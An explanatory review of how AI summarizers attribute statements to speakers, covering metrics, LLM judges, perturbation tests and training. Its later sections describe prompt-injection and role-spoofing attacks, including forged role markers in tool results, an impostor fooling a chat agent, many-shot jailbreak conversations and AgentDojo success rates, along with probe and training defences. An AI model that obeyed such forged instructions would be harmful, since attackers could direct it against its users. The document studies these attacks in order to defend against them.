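Metrics that compare meanings instead of exact words can still miss misattribution. BERTScore uses a language model to measure how close the words of two texts are in meaning. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, tested it on an invented debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money and Ringo prefers pastries. A summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72, while an accurate paraphrase scored 0.62.

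*What's under the hood* compared such scores with errors people had marked in real meeting summaries. For 35 summaries by LED, a specialized model, the researchers calculated how each score correlated with each type of error. A useful score would have a clearly negative correlation, meaning that it falls when the error is present. ROUGE-1 fell when information was missing (−0.40) or in the wrong order (−0.41). For wrong references, the category that includes misattribution, its correlation was only −0.07, and BERTScore's was 0.09.

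One score, perplexity, did correlate significantly with wrong references (0.44). Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and lower scores are better. The paper concludes that perplexity rewards wrong references, but unless the researchers reversed the scale, a positive correlation would mean that it penalizes them.

The near-zero results are weak evidence on their own, because 35 summaries is a small sample and models like LED rarely made this error. *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2024) supports them with a larger set of 170 summaries. Neither BERTScore nor any of three versions of ROUGE was lower for summaries with coreference errors, which include misattributions and unclear references, and one version of ROUGE was slightly higher (0.19).

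### Scoring one claim at a time

Researchers often use "attribution" to mean something broader than naming the right speaker. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), annotators decide whether the source text supports all the information in a summary. If Priya proposed the 14th, a summary that says "Someone proposed the 14th" would pass that test. A summary can therefore score high on attribution in this sense while naming hardly anyone.

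The five-field record of source, owner, content, time and message allows a more specific test. Suppose a model summarizes the release thread like this:

> At 09:02 Priya said that, according to Legal, the team can't ship before the 14th. At 09:05 Tom said that Priya can have the fix ready by Friday. At 09:07 Tom proposed planning for the 14th. At 11:30 Tom changed the date to the 21st.

The summary makes four claims. The tester matches each one to a message and checks the fields separately, treating the team as the owner of any claim about the release date:

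| Claim in the summary | Message | Source | Owner | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shipping before the 14th | 1 | Right | Right | Right |
| Fix ready by Friday | 2 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Plan for the 14th | 3 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Change to the 21st | 5 | Right | Right | Wrong |

Precision and recall summarize the result. Precision is the share of the summary's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the thread's claims that the summary reports correctly. The thread has six claims because Dana's message contains two.

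| What has to be right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 4/4 (100%) | 4/6 (67%) |
| Content and source | 3/4 (75%) | 3/6 (50%) |
| Content and owner | 3/4 (75%) | 3/6 (50%) |
| Content and time | 3/4 (75%) | 3/6 (50%) |
| All four | 1/4 (25%) | 1/6 (17%) |

A tester who checked only the content would find nothing false in this summary, although three of its four sentences would mislead a reader. The separate scores also help find the cause of errors. If a meeting assistant gets most owners and times right but many sources wrong, the speaker labels are the first thing to check.

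A summary can score high on precision while saying very little. The first sentence by itself has a precision of 100%, but a recall of 17%. A summary is also supposed to leave things out, so it shouldn't need perfect recall. When Ramnath and colleagues counted any missing detail as an error, 73.4% of their summaries had one. A more sensible method is to have people mark the claims that a summary must keep, such as Dana's denial and Tom's final date, and calculate recall on those.

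#### Matching claims to messages

Matching a claim to its source message is harder than the table suggests. "At 11:30 Tom changed the date to the 21st" could also come from Dana's message, which has the right time and mentions both Tom and the 21st. The claim would have the wrong source and owner if the tester matched it to Dana's message, but only the wrong time if matched to Tom's last message. Testers can choose the match with the fewest errors, as cpWER does when it matches speaker labels to people. This makes scores repeatable but may undercount the summary's errors.

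The claims also have to be the right size, and short messages such as "Make it the 21st" need enough context to make sense. Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, therefore store each statement with the minimum context a reader needs to understand it. Their method discards hedged remarks such as "Maybe we should..." and fillers such as "OK". That may suit a short summary, but a tester who did the same would lose tentative proposals, and people may later disagree about who made them.

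If a summary links its claims to messages, precision and recall can measure the links too. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) reports both so that a system can't score well by citing too much. An assistant that linked every claim to all five messages would always include the right one, but for a claim with a single source, four of the five links would be wrong. *TracSum* (2025), a test of medical summaries, checks each cited sentence separately, so it can detect a useless citation among good ones. In *Efficient Data Generation for Source-grounded Information-seeking Dialogs* (2024), people checked the links in answers about meeting transcripts. A correct link still doesn't guarantee a correct name, since a summary can say "Tom proposed the 14th" and link to the message in which Priya proposed it.

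#### Scoring one speaker at a time

Cunningham and colleagues automated part of the work by scoring each speaker separately. A language model reads only the summary and writes down the statements attributed to each person. BERTScore then compares this text with the person's original speech. In the doughnut debate, the score for the summary with reversed opinions fell from 0.72 to 0.50, below the accurate paraphrase's 0.56. The two are now in the right order, but the margin is small, and the paraphrase still scores far below a faithful summary with more literal wording (0.77).

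The method shows whose words get lost, which an average over the whole summary would hide. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to summaries that five models wrote of 50 European Parliament debates. Most of the models represented people who spoke in the middle of a debate less accurately than those who spoke early or late. Summaries by two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, left out many of the middle speakers altogether.

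### Language models as judges

Checking summaries by hand is slow. Annotators for *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* spent an average of 37 minutes on each one, looking for eight types of error. Developers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

Ramnath and colleagues tested four judges on the 192 summaries that people had already checked. They gave the judge a definition of one type of error, with examples, and asked whether each sentence of the summary contained that error. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries that a judge catches and the share of correct ones that it passes:

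| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped speaker | 70.8% | 72.9% | 69.7% | 58.7% |
| Wrong order of turns | 78.4% | 73.4% | 72.7% | 54.4% |
| Missed turn | 82.9% | 60.3% | 64.3% | 54.8% |
| Viewpoint distortion | 78.0% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 57.4% |

Guessing would score 50%. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because most summaries have no swapped speaker, so a judge that passed every summary would score high.

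Claude's small lead on swapped speakers means little, because at most 46 of the summaries had this error and catching one more would raise a judge's balanced accuracy by at least a point. GPT-5's lead on missed turns and viewpoint distortion is too large to dismiss this way. A developer who wants to find dropped objections has good reason to choose GPT-5, even though it did no better than Claude on swapped speakers. Ramnath and colleagues made little effort to improve their prompts, so all four judges might do better with more careful instructions.

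#### What 73% means in practice

Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries credit the wrong person, and a judge is right 73% of the time on both faulty and correct summaries:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 faulty summaries | 73 | 27 |
| 900 correct summaries | 243 | 657 |

Only 73 of the 316 summaries the judge flags (23%) are faulty, and someone would have to reread all 316 to find them. The judge is still some help, because only 4% of the summaries it passes are faulty, compared with 10% of all summaries.

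A judge that caught half of the faulty summaries and passed 96% of the correct ones would also have a balanced accuracy of 73%. It would flag only 86 summaries, and 50 of those flags (58%) would be right, but it would miss 50 faulty summaries instead of 27. Anyone choosing a judge therefore needs to know both rates, not just their average.

#### Better results on other tests

Some judges have done much better. MESA, the judge in *Is my Meeting Summary Good?*, runs on GPT-4o and checks one type of error at a time. Its balanced accuracy on coreference errors was 85.3% when it gave a verdict in one step, and 89.0% when it first listed possible errors and rated each one before scoring the summary.

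GPT-4o is older than GPT-5, so its higher score probably reflects an easier test. Many of the summaries came from older models, which made more obvious mistakes. Also, not all coreference errors are misattributions. MESA rated errors as much more severe than people did. Even after feedback on its ratings, its average severity for coreference errors differed from the human average by about 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Its scores are therefore more useful for finding possible errors than for deciding which ones matter.

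P-MESA, a later version that also considers who will read the summary, scored 91.7% on factual errors in a test on 48 summaries. Kirstein and colleagues report that it missed 7.2% of the errors and wrongly flagged 9.4% of the correct items. If it did equally well on misattribution in the example above, it would catch about 93 of the 100 faulty summaries and wrongly flag about 85 correct ones, so nearly half of its flags would still be false.

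The most recent results come from *Evaluation-as-Search*, a Microsoft paper in which Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) built MARC, a judge based on GPT-5.2 that checks answers to questions about meetings. To test MARC, they had GPT-5.2 plant one factual error in each of 239 answers that MARC had rated as good. MARC caught 93 of the 95 swapped speakers and all 12 time errors, but only 44 of the 56 changed numbers.

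These figures are encouraging, but they measure only how many errors MARC caught. Every answer in the test contained an error, so a judge that flagged everything would have scored perfectly. GPT-5.2 both planted the errors and judged them, and it had to cite a passage that contradicted each one. Natural misattributions can be less clear-cut, for example when two people make similar proposals.

A second test with 90 other answers did include good ones. MARC found 81% of the failures, and 85% of its flags were correct. These figures cover every kind of failure. Three Claude judges supplied the expected ratings, which the researchers then checked. The researchers had deliberately degraded a third of the answers, so in everyday use, where errors are rarer, a larger share of the flags would be false.

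#### When the judge has the wrong evidence

An LLM judge can also be too lenient about details. *Frame of Reference* (2026) found that one agreed with people on 36 of 40 answers, but sometimes accepted a "red bottle" when the right answer was a blue one. A judge checking a summary might similarly accept "Priya will have the fix ready by Friday" because the task and the date are right, even though the name is wrong. Asking about the name in a separate question should make this less likely.

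If a meeting transcript labels the wrong speaker and the summary repeats the error, a judge that compares the two will approve the wrong name. Wrong labels can distort other judgments too. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) reports that 16.1% of the segments in one collection of German counselling conversations had the wrong speaker label. Correcting the labels raised the correlation between automatic and expert quality ratings from 0.40 to 0.49.

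For now, people need to check the speaker labels in any recording used as a test. A model judge that listens to the recording could in principle catch a wrong label, but *SpeakerSleuth* (2026), which tested whether models notice when a speaker's voice changes during a dialogue, found that the models gave more weight to whether the text made sense than to the sound.

### Changing one detail at a time

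A high score on ordinary conversations may only mean that the names were easy to guess. Testers can find out by changing one detail of a conversation and comparing the new summary with the old one. The example thread allows at least five such tests:

| Change to the thread | What a correct summary does |
|---|---|
| Exchange "Priya" and "Tom" everywhere | Exchanges the two names and keeps the rest |
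| Divide the same five messages among five people | Credits each message to its new sender |
| Add "On Tuesday Tom wrote: the 28th is fine" to Dana's message | Reports that Dana quoted Tom, not simply that Tom wrote it |
| Add a message from an outsider with the display name "Tom" | Keeps the two accounts apart |
| Remove the sender of "I can have the fix ready by Friday" | Reports the offer without naming anyone |

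#### Swapped names

*Reducing Sensitivity on Speaker Names for Text Generation from Dialogues* describes a procedure for the first test. The researchers replaced the speakers' names in each dialogue with five different sets of names and had the model summarize every version. They then put the original names back into the summaries. If names did nothing but identify the speakers, the five summaries would be identical. The researchers measured the difference as:

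sensitivity = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of summaries

In a pilot test with BART, changing the names changed 74% of the summaries. The content was different in about 70% of those, or roughly half of all the summaries.

The researchers measured similarity with ROUGE and BERTScore, whose scores barely change when one speaker is swapped for another. A test of attribution would have to compare the summaries claim by claim, and also check them against the thread, because a model can be consistently wrong. For example, a model that credited everything to whoever spoke first would make the same mistake under every set of names and appear perfectly stable.

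#### More speakers

Whether models do worse with larger groups depends on what the test measures. In *Omnilingual-MsASR* (2026), models transcribed recordings with up to 20 speakers. Gemini 3.7 Flash's cpWER, an error rate that counts both wrong words and wrong speakers, rose from 39% with two speakers to 111% in the largest groups. *AHELM* (2025) found that models answered questions about conversations equally well regardless of how many people took part.

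The two results are compatible, because a model can often answer a question about a conversation without knowing who said what. In AHELM, models did badly when asked for the name of the first or second speaker. A useful test therefore needs questions that can't be answered without knowing who spoke. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) includes some whose answer options are voice samples, so the model has to match a voice rather than choose a plausible name.

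Larger groups usually also have longer conversations with more interruptions. Dividing the same five messages among more people avoids this by keeping the length the same, but the messages have to remain plausible. For example, a colleague added to the conversation who writes "Make it the 21st" would need the authority to change the date.

#### False quotations and borrowed names

A test with a false quotation needs a matching version in which Tom wrote the quoted sentence earlier in the thread. Otherwise, a model that treated every quotation as doubtful would get full marks. In the matching version, the summary should credit Tom directly, because his original message confirms the quotation.

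The test of display names also needs two versions. In one, an outsider uses Tom's name from a different account, and the summary should keep the two people apart. In the other, Tom changes his display name halfway through, and the summary should attribute the messages under both names to him.

The model can pass either version reliably only if it receives the account numbers. Testers can run each version with and without the numbers. If the model fails only when they are missing, the software is at fault for not supplying them. If it still fails with the numbers in its input, the model isn't using them properly.

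#### Speakers that nobody can identify

Some claims in a test should have no identifiable speaker, so that guessing a name counts as an error. GroupMemBench includes questions with no answer in the chat for a similar reason. But removing a speaker's label doesn't always make the speaker unknowable. If Dana replied "Thanks, Tom" straight after an unlabeled offer to fix a bug, a good summarizer could work out that Tom made the offer. Testers can check by asking several people to identify the speaker. If they all choose Tom for the same good reason, the summary should be allowed to name him.

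The score has to count needlessly vague attributions as errors, along with wrong names. A summary that used "someone said" throughout would never credit the wrong person, but Priya and Tom couldn't use it to find out who was fixing the bug.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates safety

Testing against deliberate deception is different because the attacker can try again after a failed attempt. Ash, the agent on Discord, refused an impostor in one channel but accepted the same person in another. Ash would have passed a test that included only the first attempt.

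A persistent attacker can succeed even if the assistant rarely fails. Suppose an assistant resists 98% of the attacks in a fixed test. If an attacker sends 50 different emails, each with an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, and variations on a bad idea may all fail, but an attacker who finds one version that works can keep using it.

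*Evaluation-as-Search* measured how much a tester gains by learning from earlier attempts, though with honest questions rather than attacks. One program wrote 200 questions about a meeting in a single batch. Another wrote ten at a time and used the results to choose what kind of question to try next. On five transcripts, the single batch exposed errors in 4.5% of answers and the adaptive version in 7.1%. A third version, which chose the kinds of question at random, exposed errors in 2.9%.

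The adaptive and random versions did equally well in the first round. By the fifteenth, the adaptive version had found about 3.5 times as many errors as the random one. This suggests that it gained its lead by learning, not by starting with better questions. Someone trying to deceive an assistant could learn from failed emails in the same way if they could see or guess how the assistant responded.

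A fixed test also becomes less informative as models change. Khairy and colleagues gave the newer GPT-5.2-chat the questions that GPT-4.1-mini had answered badly, and GPT-5.2-chat failed only 17% of them. That partly reflects real progress, since a new search aimed at GPT-5.2-chat found errors in 5.2% of its answers, compared with 15.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. But the new search also found mistakes that the old questions would have missed.

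Misattribution made up 10.7% of GPT-5.2-chat's failures and 19.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's. Multiplying by the overall failure rates gives roughly 0.6% and 3% of all answers. The questions were chosen to be difficult, but nobody was trying to impersonate anyone, so these rates don't measure how the models would handle a forged quotation or someone using another person's name.

To estimate that risk, testers would need to know how the defences work, have a set number of attempts and be free to change their approach after each one. They should report the number of attempts, because "no successful attack" is much weaker evidence after five attempts than after five thousand. Developers can still use a fixed set of attacks after a repair to check whether one that used to work has started working again.

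## Can models be trained to keep sources apart?

Training can teach a model to keep sources apart, but so far it has mostly helped with the kinds of mistakes in the training examples. One method reduced wrong references in chat summaries, and another taught a small model to record who said what nearly as well as a larger one. Training against deception has worked more narrowly. Models that learned to ignore either misleading content or forged markers were still fooled by the other.

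The first two methods are about named people. The experiments on deception are about roles such as user and tool.

### Learning from deliberately wrong summaries

Around 2021, training usually taught a summarizer to assign higher probability to each word of a human-written summary, and gave names no more weight than other words. In an initial check of 19 chats, Tang, Nair and colleagues found that wrong references and missing information made up almost half of all errors. They then added two objectives to this training.

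The first is contrastive, which means the model learns from wrong examples as well as right ones. The researchers made wrong summaries by swapping nouns in the human-written ones, so that "Mohit asked Darlene about the test" could become "Darlene asked Mohit about the test". They also replaced names and pronouns in some conversations and had the model summarize the damaged versions. Other wrong summaries had missing information or false numbers. Training then pushed the model's internal representations of right and wrong summaries apart.

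The second objective deals with "I" and "we". It picks two words from a conversation and has the model predict whether they come from the same speaker. In the example thread, the right answer would be yes for "Friday" and "21st" in Tom's two messages, and no for Tom's "Friday" and Priya's "plan". The full training objective adds the parts together:

total loss = imitation loss + α × contrastive loss + β × same-speaker loss

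The weights α and β set how much the new parts count. The table shows the share of summaries with at least one wrong reference, before and after the change:

| Model | 100 chats, before | 100 chats, after | 20 meetings, before | 20 meetings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 37% | 17% | 35% | 30% |
| Pegasus | 25% | 18% | 35% | 30% |
| T5 | 46% | 13% | 50% | 50% |

The improvement on chats is large, especially for T5. In the chat about the crashed car, T5 no longer wrote "his red Honda", as if the car were Mike's, but "a red Honda just like Mike's". There is almost no evidence of a benefit on meetings, where a difference of five points amounts to one summary.

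Tang, Nair and colleagues think the same-speaker objective probably produced most of the gain on chats. But they report results only for models trained with both objectives, so the swapped names, which targeted the same mistake, may also have contributed. The error category also includes unclear pronouns, so the drop in misattribution alone is unknown.

The same-speaker objective needs no hand-labeled data, because chat software already stores who sent each message. Meeting transcripts are less suitable because diarization can put Dana's words under Tom's label, and the model would then learn that they belong to Tom.

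### Training a model to record who said what

Zheng and colleagues' SPEAKERMEM-R1, published in September 2026, applies training at an earlier stage, when software stores a conversation. The system keeps two sets of records. Ordinary code saves every message word for word, with its sender, time and channel. A language model called the Writer then adds short derived records, each with a source, an owner and links to the supporting messages.

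There are four kinds of derived record:

- lasting facts about a person, including their opinions and habits
- one person's view of another
- events and decisions that involve several people
- the group's norms and the exceptions to them

The Writer reads a stretch of new messages together with the member list and the current records. It can add a record, update one or do nothing. Code then checks the Writer's output and fills in the time and the links, so the Writer can't make up a timestamp.

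For Dana's "Tom told me the 21st", the Writer should enter Dana as the source and Tom as the owner. Group decisions are less clear-cut. Under its instructions, the Writer should record a group decision when one person announces it for everyone, typically with a phrase like "we will go with X". Priya's "Then let's plan the 14th" is similar to that phrase. If the Writer filed it as a group decision, the record would contain an agreement that Dana later denies. It would still name Priya as the source and link to her message, so someone could trace the mistake.

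To answer a question, the system searches the original messages and looks up the derived records person by person. If it has no record for someone, it uses that person's messages instead. If it finds no messages either, it gives the answering model an empty entry to make the gap visible.

#### What the reward measures

Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model small enough to run on a company's own computers, to act as the Writer. They first trained it to imitate records written mostly by a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes the better attempts more likely. They had the Writer process each conversation eight times and compared its attempts at the same points.

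The reward has three main parts: well-formed actions without duplicates (20% of the weight), the match between the Writer's records and the reference records (45%), and how much the derived records improve answers compared with using the original messages alone (35%).

In the matching part, a derived record earns credit only if its source, owner and kind all match those of a reference record. A perfectly worded record with the wrong source earns nothing. Each owner gets a score between 0 and 1, which falls if the Writer omits records or adds superfluous ones. The group counts as one more owner. The main term of this part is:

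structural score = 0.8 × average score over all owners + 0.2 × lowest score of any owner

Suppose two Writers record the release thread, and one of them nearly ignores Dana:

| Owner | Writer A | Writer B |
|---|---|---|
| Priya | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Tom | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Dana | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| The group | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Lowest | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Structural score | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The two Writers would tie if they were scored only on the average, even though Writer A has lost most of the records about the only person who objected. Adding the worst-person term puts Writer B ahead.

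The term matters more in larger groups. If 20 owners all score 0.9, the structural score is 0.9. If the Writer then misses one of them completely, the average falls only to 0.855, but the structural score falls to 0.684. However, the term adds no further penalty for missing a second person, because the lowest score is already zero, so the structural score falls by only another 0.036.

The worst-person term makes up only about 7% of the total reward weight (0.45 × 0.8 × 0.2), since links between old and new records also count towards the matching part. Zheng and colleagues report no training run without the term, so its effect on the results is unknown.

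#### What the training gained

The training set consisted of ten short group chats from SocialMemBench and five that the researchers wrote by hand to practise updates and small talk. For the test, they used ten other SocialMemBench chats with 305 questions, and changed only the Writer:

| Writer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, imitation only | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after reinforcement learning | 68.2% |
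| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no special training | 71.5% |

Reinforcement learning gave the system 33 more correct answers and closed about three quarters of the gap to the larger model. Three repeated runs gave almost the same results. The questions cover decisions, relationships and changes over time as well as speakers, so the gain doesn't measure attribution alone. The test chats also came from the same benchmark as most of the training chats, and Zheng and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence that the training carries over to other fields.

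Only 20 of the 452 actions in training were updates, so the model had little practice with changes like the one from the 14th to the 21st.

#### Records compared with the full conversation

SocialMemBench chats are short enough for a model to read in full, so Zheng and colleagues could compare their system with simply handing over the whole conversation. In these runs, as they describe them, one large model wrote the records, searched them and answered the questions. The comparison therefore tests the design of the memory, not the small trained Writer. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

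| What the model received | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all questions | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, who said it | GPT-5.6-luna, all questions | GPT-5.6-luna, who said it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 69.4 | 73.8 | 71.3 | 82.5 |
| SPEAKERMEM-R1, single search | 69.2 | 90.0 | not tested | not tested |
| SPEAKERMEM-R1, second search allowed | 64.9 | 80.0 | 64.4 | 83.8 |

Across all questions, reading the full text worked at least as well as using the records, and clearly better for GPT-5.6-luna. But the records helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash identify speakers. The percentages fit a category of 80 questions, which would make its best result with the records 13 answers better than with the full text. For GPT-5.6-luna, the difference would be one answer. It was already better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash at identifying speakers from the full text, so there was less room for improvement.

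Both methods did very badly on questions about where each member of a group stood, which a summary of a disagreement has to report. SPEAKERMEM-R1 answered at most 9.1% of them correctly, even though it keeps a separate entry for each person. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 18.2% correctly when given the whole conversation. This category seems to contain only about 22 questions, and an answer can be marked wrong for a mistake about one member.

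The original messages mattered more than the derived records. Without the records, accuracy on SocialMemBench fell from 69.2% to 54.8%, and without the messages it fell to 42.6%. Removing the messages also hurt accuracy more on the two benchmarks whose conversations were too long to provide in full. On one of them, GroupMemBench, plain keyword search still scored higher than SPEAKERMEM-R1 (46.2% to 42.7%) when GPT-5.6-luna was the model.

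### Training against forged roles

Since ordinary conversations contain no forgeries, Edelman and colleagues studied what happens when training adds some, first in a toy model with two layers.

The toy conversations consisted of meaningless tokens, drawn from a different distribution for each role, so the content of a message hinted at its role, as style does in real text. The model's replies followed one distribution after a user message and another after a tool result. The researchers could therefore tell from its predictions which role it had assigned to the previous message.

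Training had three phases:

1. In the first, nine tenths of the text had no markers between messages. The rest had markers made of ordinary tokens, like those that appear in text from the web.
2. In the second, special tokens separated the messages, and all content matched its role.
3. In the third, half of the conversations included messages with another role's content. The correct reply still depended on the real role.

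After the second phase, the toy model ignored forged markers but failed on misleading content. After the third, it handled misleading content well but failed on forged markers. An attack that combined the two worked after both phases.

The model's attention, which shows what parts of the input it drew on, changed accordingly. After the second phase, it went mainly to the content of the message. After the third, it went to the latest role name that seemed to start a message, whether the marker before it was real or forged. The last two phases contained no forged markers, so treating every marker as real worked as well in them as accepting only special tokens. The first phase had even taught the model that typed markers separate messages.

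To see whether a real model behaves the same way, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B extra training on one kind of forgery at a time. They then used the "Who Said What" test with attacks, tasks and wordings that hadn't appeared in training:

| Conversation | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
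| Forged markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each kind of training worked perfectly on new examples of the same kind. A model trained on a few forged formats also resisted forged formats that were not in its training data. But this training did not help against misleading content, and training on misleading content helped with only some of the foreign markers.

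A developer could train on both kinds together, and Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may solve these attacks that way. But they report no such model, and they expect that a more sophisticated forgery could still succeed. Their test also covers only whether a message was a tool result, and neither version of Qwen learned to tell Priya's words from Tom's.

### Using probes to catch role confusion

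The software around a model always has a record of each message's real role. If it could also detect which role the model has assigned to a passage, it could raise an alarm whenever the two differ.

Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model whether the user had sent a passage. In 1,000 conversations each, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B wrongly attributed every forgery to the user, but no genuine tool results, so their answers could be used to detect forgeries. This check is slow, and an attacker can easily defeat it. When the forged text also included an instruction to attribute everything to a tool, the check caught none of the forgeries with Gemma and a quarter of them with Qwen.

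Their second method used probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. The original role probes were trained on single passages of web text, but they trained the new ones on whole invented conversations filled with random tokens, so the probes couldn't infer the role from the content. For each token, the probe estimates whether the model is treating it as part of a tool result. If the probe classifies any token inside a real tool result as something else, the software flags the whole result.

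These probes still caught every forgery in the test where direct questions had failed. In a wider test, they detected more than 99% of the forgeries that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, with no false alarms. They also beat both classifiers trained on real attacks and the best of over 100 versions of the original probes for each model.

The probes raised no false alarms on the roughly 2,150 clean conversations in that test, but their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in 700, which could mean many false alarms a day in a busy email service. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show how well the probes would detect attacks by someone trying to fool them.

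The probes can detect only role spoofing, in which text imitates another role. They could miss an email like Forcepoint's invented thread, which misled an assistant without imitating the user. The probes also need access to the model's activations, so a company that uses a closed model through its developer's interface would depend on the developer to run them. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic already uses probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

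A similar alarm might be possible for named people, since chat software records who sent each message. The probe would need a question that works with any set of names. The same-speaker question from Tang, Nair and colleagues might work, because it is only about whether two words come from one person. None of these researchers built such a probe.

### Marking the source on every token

A special token marks a role once, at the start of a message, and the model has to apply that role to everything that follows. Several researchers have tried to give models information about roles more directly.

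A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. *Role embeddings making authorship more salient to LLMs* (Panickssery and Ackerman, 2025) adds a second list that depends only on the token's real role. The paper describes this as colouring the text. A sender can type a fake role marker but can't change the colour, because the software sets it.

Researchers tested role embeddings on Llama 3 using an attack in which one user message contains a long invented conversation where an "assistant" repeatedly misbehaves. The more examples the message contains, the more likely the real model is to misbehave too. Ordinary training on such attacks lowers the initial risk but doesn't slow its growth as examples are added. With role embeddings, the risk grew more slowly than in a model that had the same training without them. Adding the embeddings at nearly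 every layer of the model worked better than adding them only at the input.

But the version with colour at nearly every layer did worse than the comparison model at continuing sequences of numbers, a harmless task in which a model should learn from earlier examples. Panickssery and Ackerman used only about 2,000 training examples, and suggest that a model trained with role embeddings from an earlier stage might avoid the problem. They measured resistance to bad examples, and didn't ask the model who had written what.

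Wu and colleagues also added role information to the input, with improvements of up to 15.75% and 18.68% on two sets of tests, according to a reader's comment under *A Mechanistic Explanation of Prompt Injection*.

*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to separate system text from user text often relied on the type of task or on how close a passage was to the beginning of the input. More varied training examples fixed these shortcuts one at a time but didn't solve the underlying problem. The researchers then changed the position number assigned to each token, leaving gaps between messages, which made the boundaries clearer.

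Guinan Su and three colleagues (2026) go further with a design that gives each role a separate stream, so user text and tool results no longer share one sequence. Edelman and colleagues note that the studies of role embeddings, position gaps and separate streams all report better resistance to prompt injection, but none of them tested forged special tokens. We therefore don't yet know whether these changes stop the attack that fooled Qwen.

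#### A separate role for each person

All these methods separate roles, but a group chat usually arrives inside a single role. Yang, Zhu and colleagues describe, but didn't test, a "native" format that gives each participant a role. Special tokens would mark where Priya's words end and Tom's begin, and a participant couldn't forge them by typing "Tom:" at the start of a line.

A model would need training conversations with several users before it could make sense of the new roles in the template. Yang, Zhu and colleagues point out that models learn from examples with one user, and that training on people's preferences usually reduces those preferences to a single score. Since a template can't contain every possible name, the software would probably use neutral roles such as "participant 1" and supply a list matching them to names.

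Such roles would also be only as accurate as the data used to assign them. They could reliably pass a chat platform's account information to the model, but they couldn't correct a wrong speaker label in a meeting transcript. An email with quoted replies would first have to be split by author.

### Ranking sources is not the same as identifying them

Early chat models learned to follow instructions but not to choose between conflicting ones. Developers have since trained models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI set out in 2024. As Edelman and colleagues summarize it, a developer's instructions take priority over a user's, and a user's over anything in a tool result.

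OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which set out how the companies' models should behave, give similar guidance on text from third parties. If an email or file contains instructions, the model should treat them as information about that text, not as orders, unless its user has asked it to act on them. An assistant summarizing Tom's message "Make it the 21st" should report the message and not change the calendar.

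The hierarchy helps only if the model has identified the source correctly. Role spoofing exploits this. A forged request doesn't ask the model to ignore the ranking, and instead passes itself off as coming from the user. Edelman and colleagues measured the effect in AgentDojo, a test environment for assistants that use tools. They compared how often models carried out an attacker's task when the real user requested it and when a forged user message inside a tool result did:

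| Model | Real user | Forged user message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Three of these models refused many of the tasks, but they followed forged requests about as often as real requests from the user. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted better, though it still followed forged requests about two thirds as often as real ones.

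The conditions favoured the attacker, who could put any characters into the tool result. With AgentDojo's default formatting, which alters some characters, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5. In another common format, Opus 5 followed the forged message 83.6% as often as it followed the real user's.

Giving a model the source doesn't guarantee that it will apply the ranking, either. Yang, Zhu and colleagues gave four older models a list of verified users with their roles and levels of authority, along with a procedure for settling conflicts. Accuracy in carrying out the right instructions rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B and fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini were too small to distinguish from chance.

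A more basic limit for summaries is that the hierarchy doesn't distinguish between senders in a thread fetched with a tool. All five messages in the release thread would have the same low rank, and so would a message from an outsider calling himself Tom. A model could follow the hierarchy perfectly, refuse every instruction in the thread, and still write that Tom proposed the 14th.

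## What can the software around the model guarantee?

Ordinary software can guarantee that the name and time beside a claim match the cited message, but not that the model chose the right message, interpreted it correctly or included everything important. In a chat, where the platform records every sender, software can rule out invented senders. It can guarantee much less in a meeting, because the speaker labels are themselves software estimates.

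### A design in which code writes the names

The model decides what to report and which message supports it, and code fills in who sent that message and when:

1. The platform numbers the messages and stores the account number, time and exact text of each one.
2. The model receives the numbered messages and writes a list of claims. Each claim cites a message and uses a placeholder, such as SENDER-3, in place of the sender's name.
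3. Code replaces each placeholder with the name registered to that account, and adds the time. It rejects a claim that cites nothing, cites a message that doesn't exist, or includes a name that isn't in the cited message.
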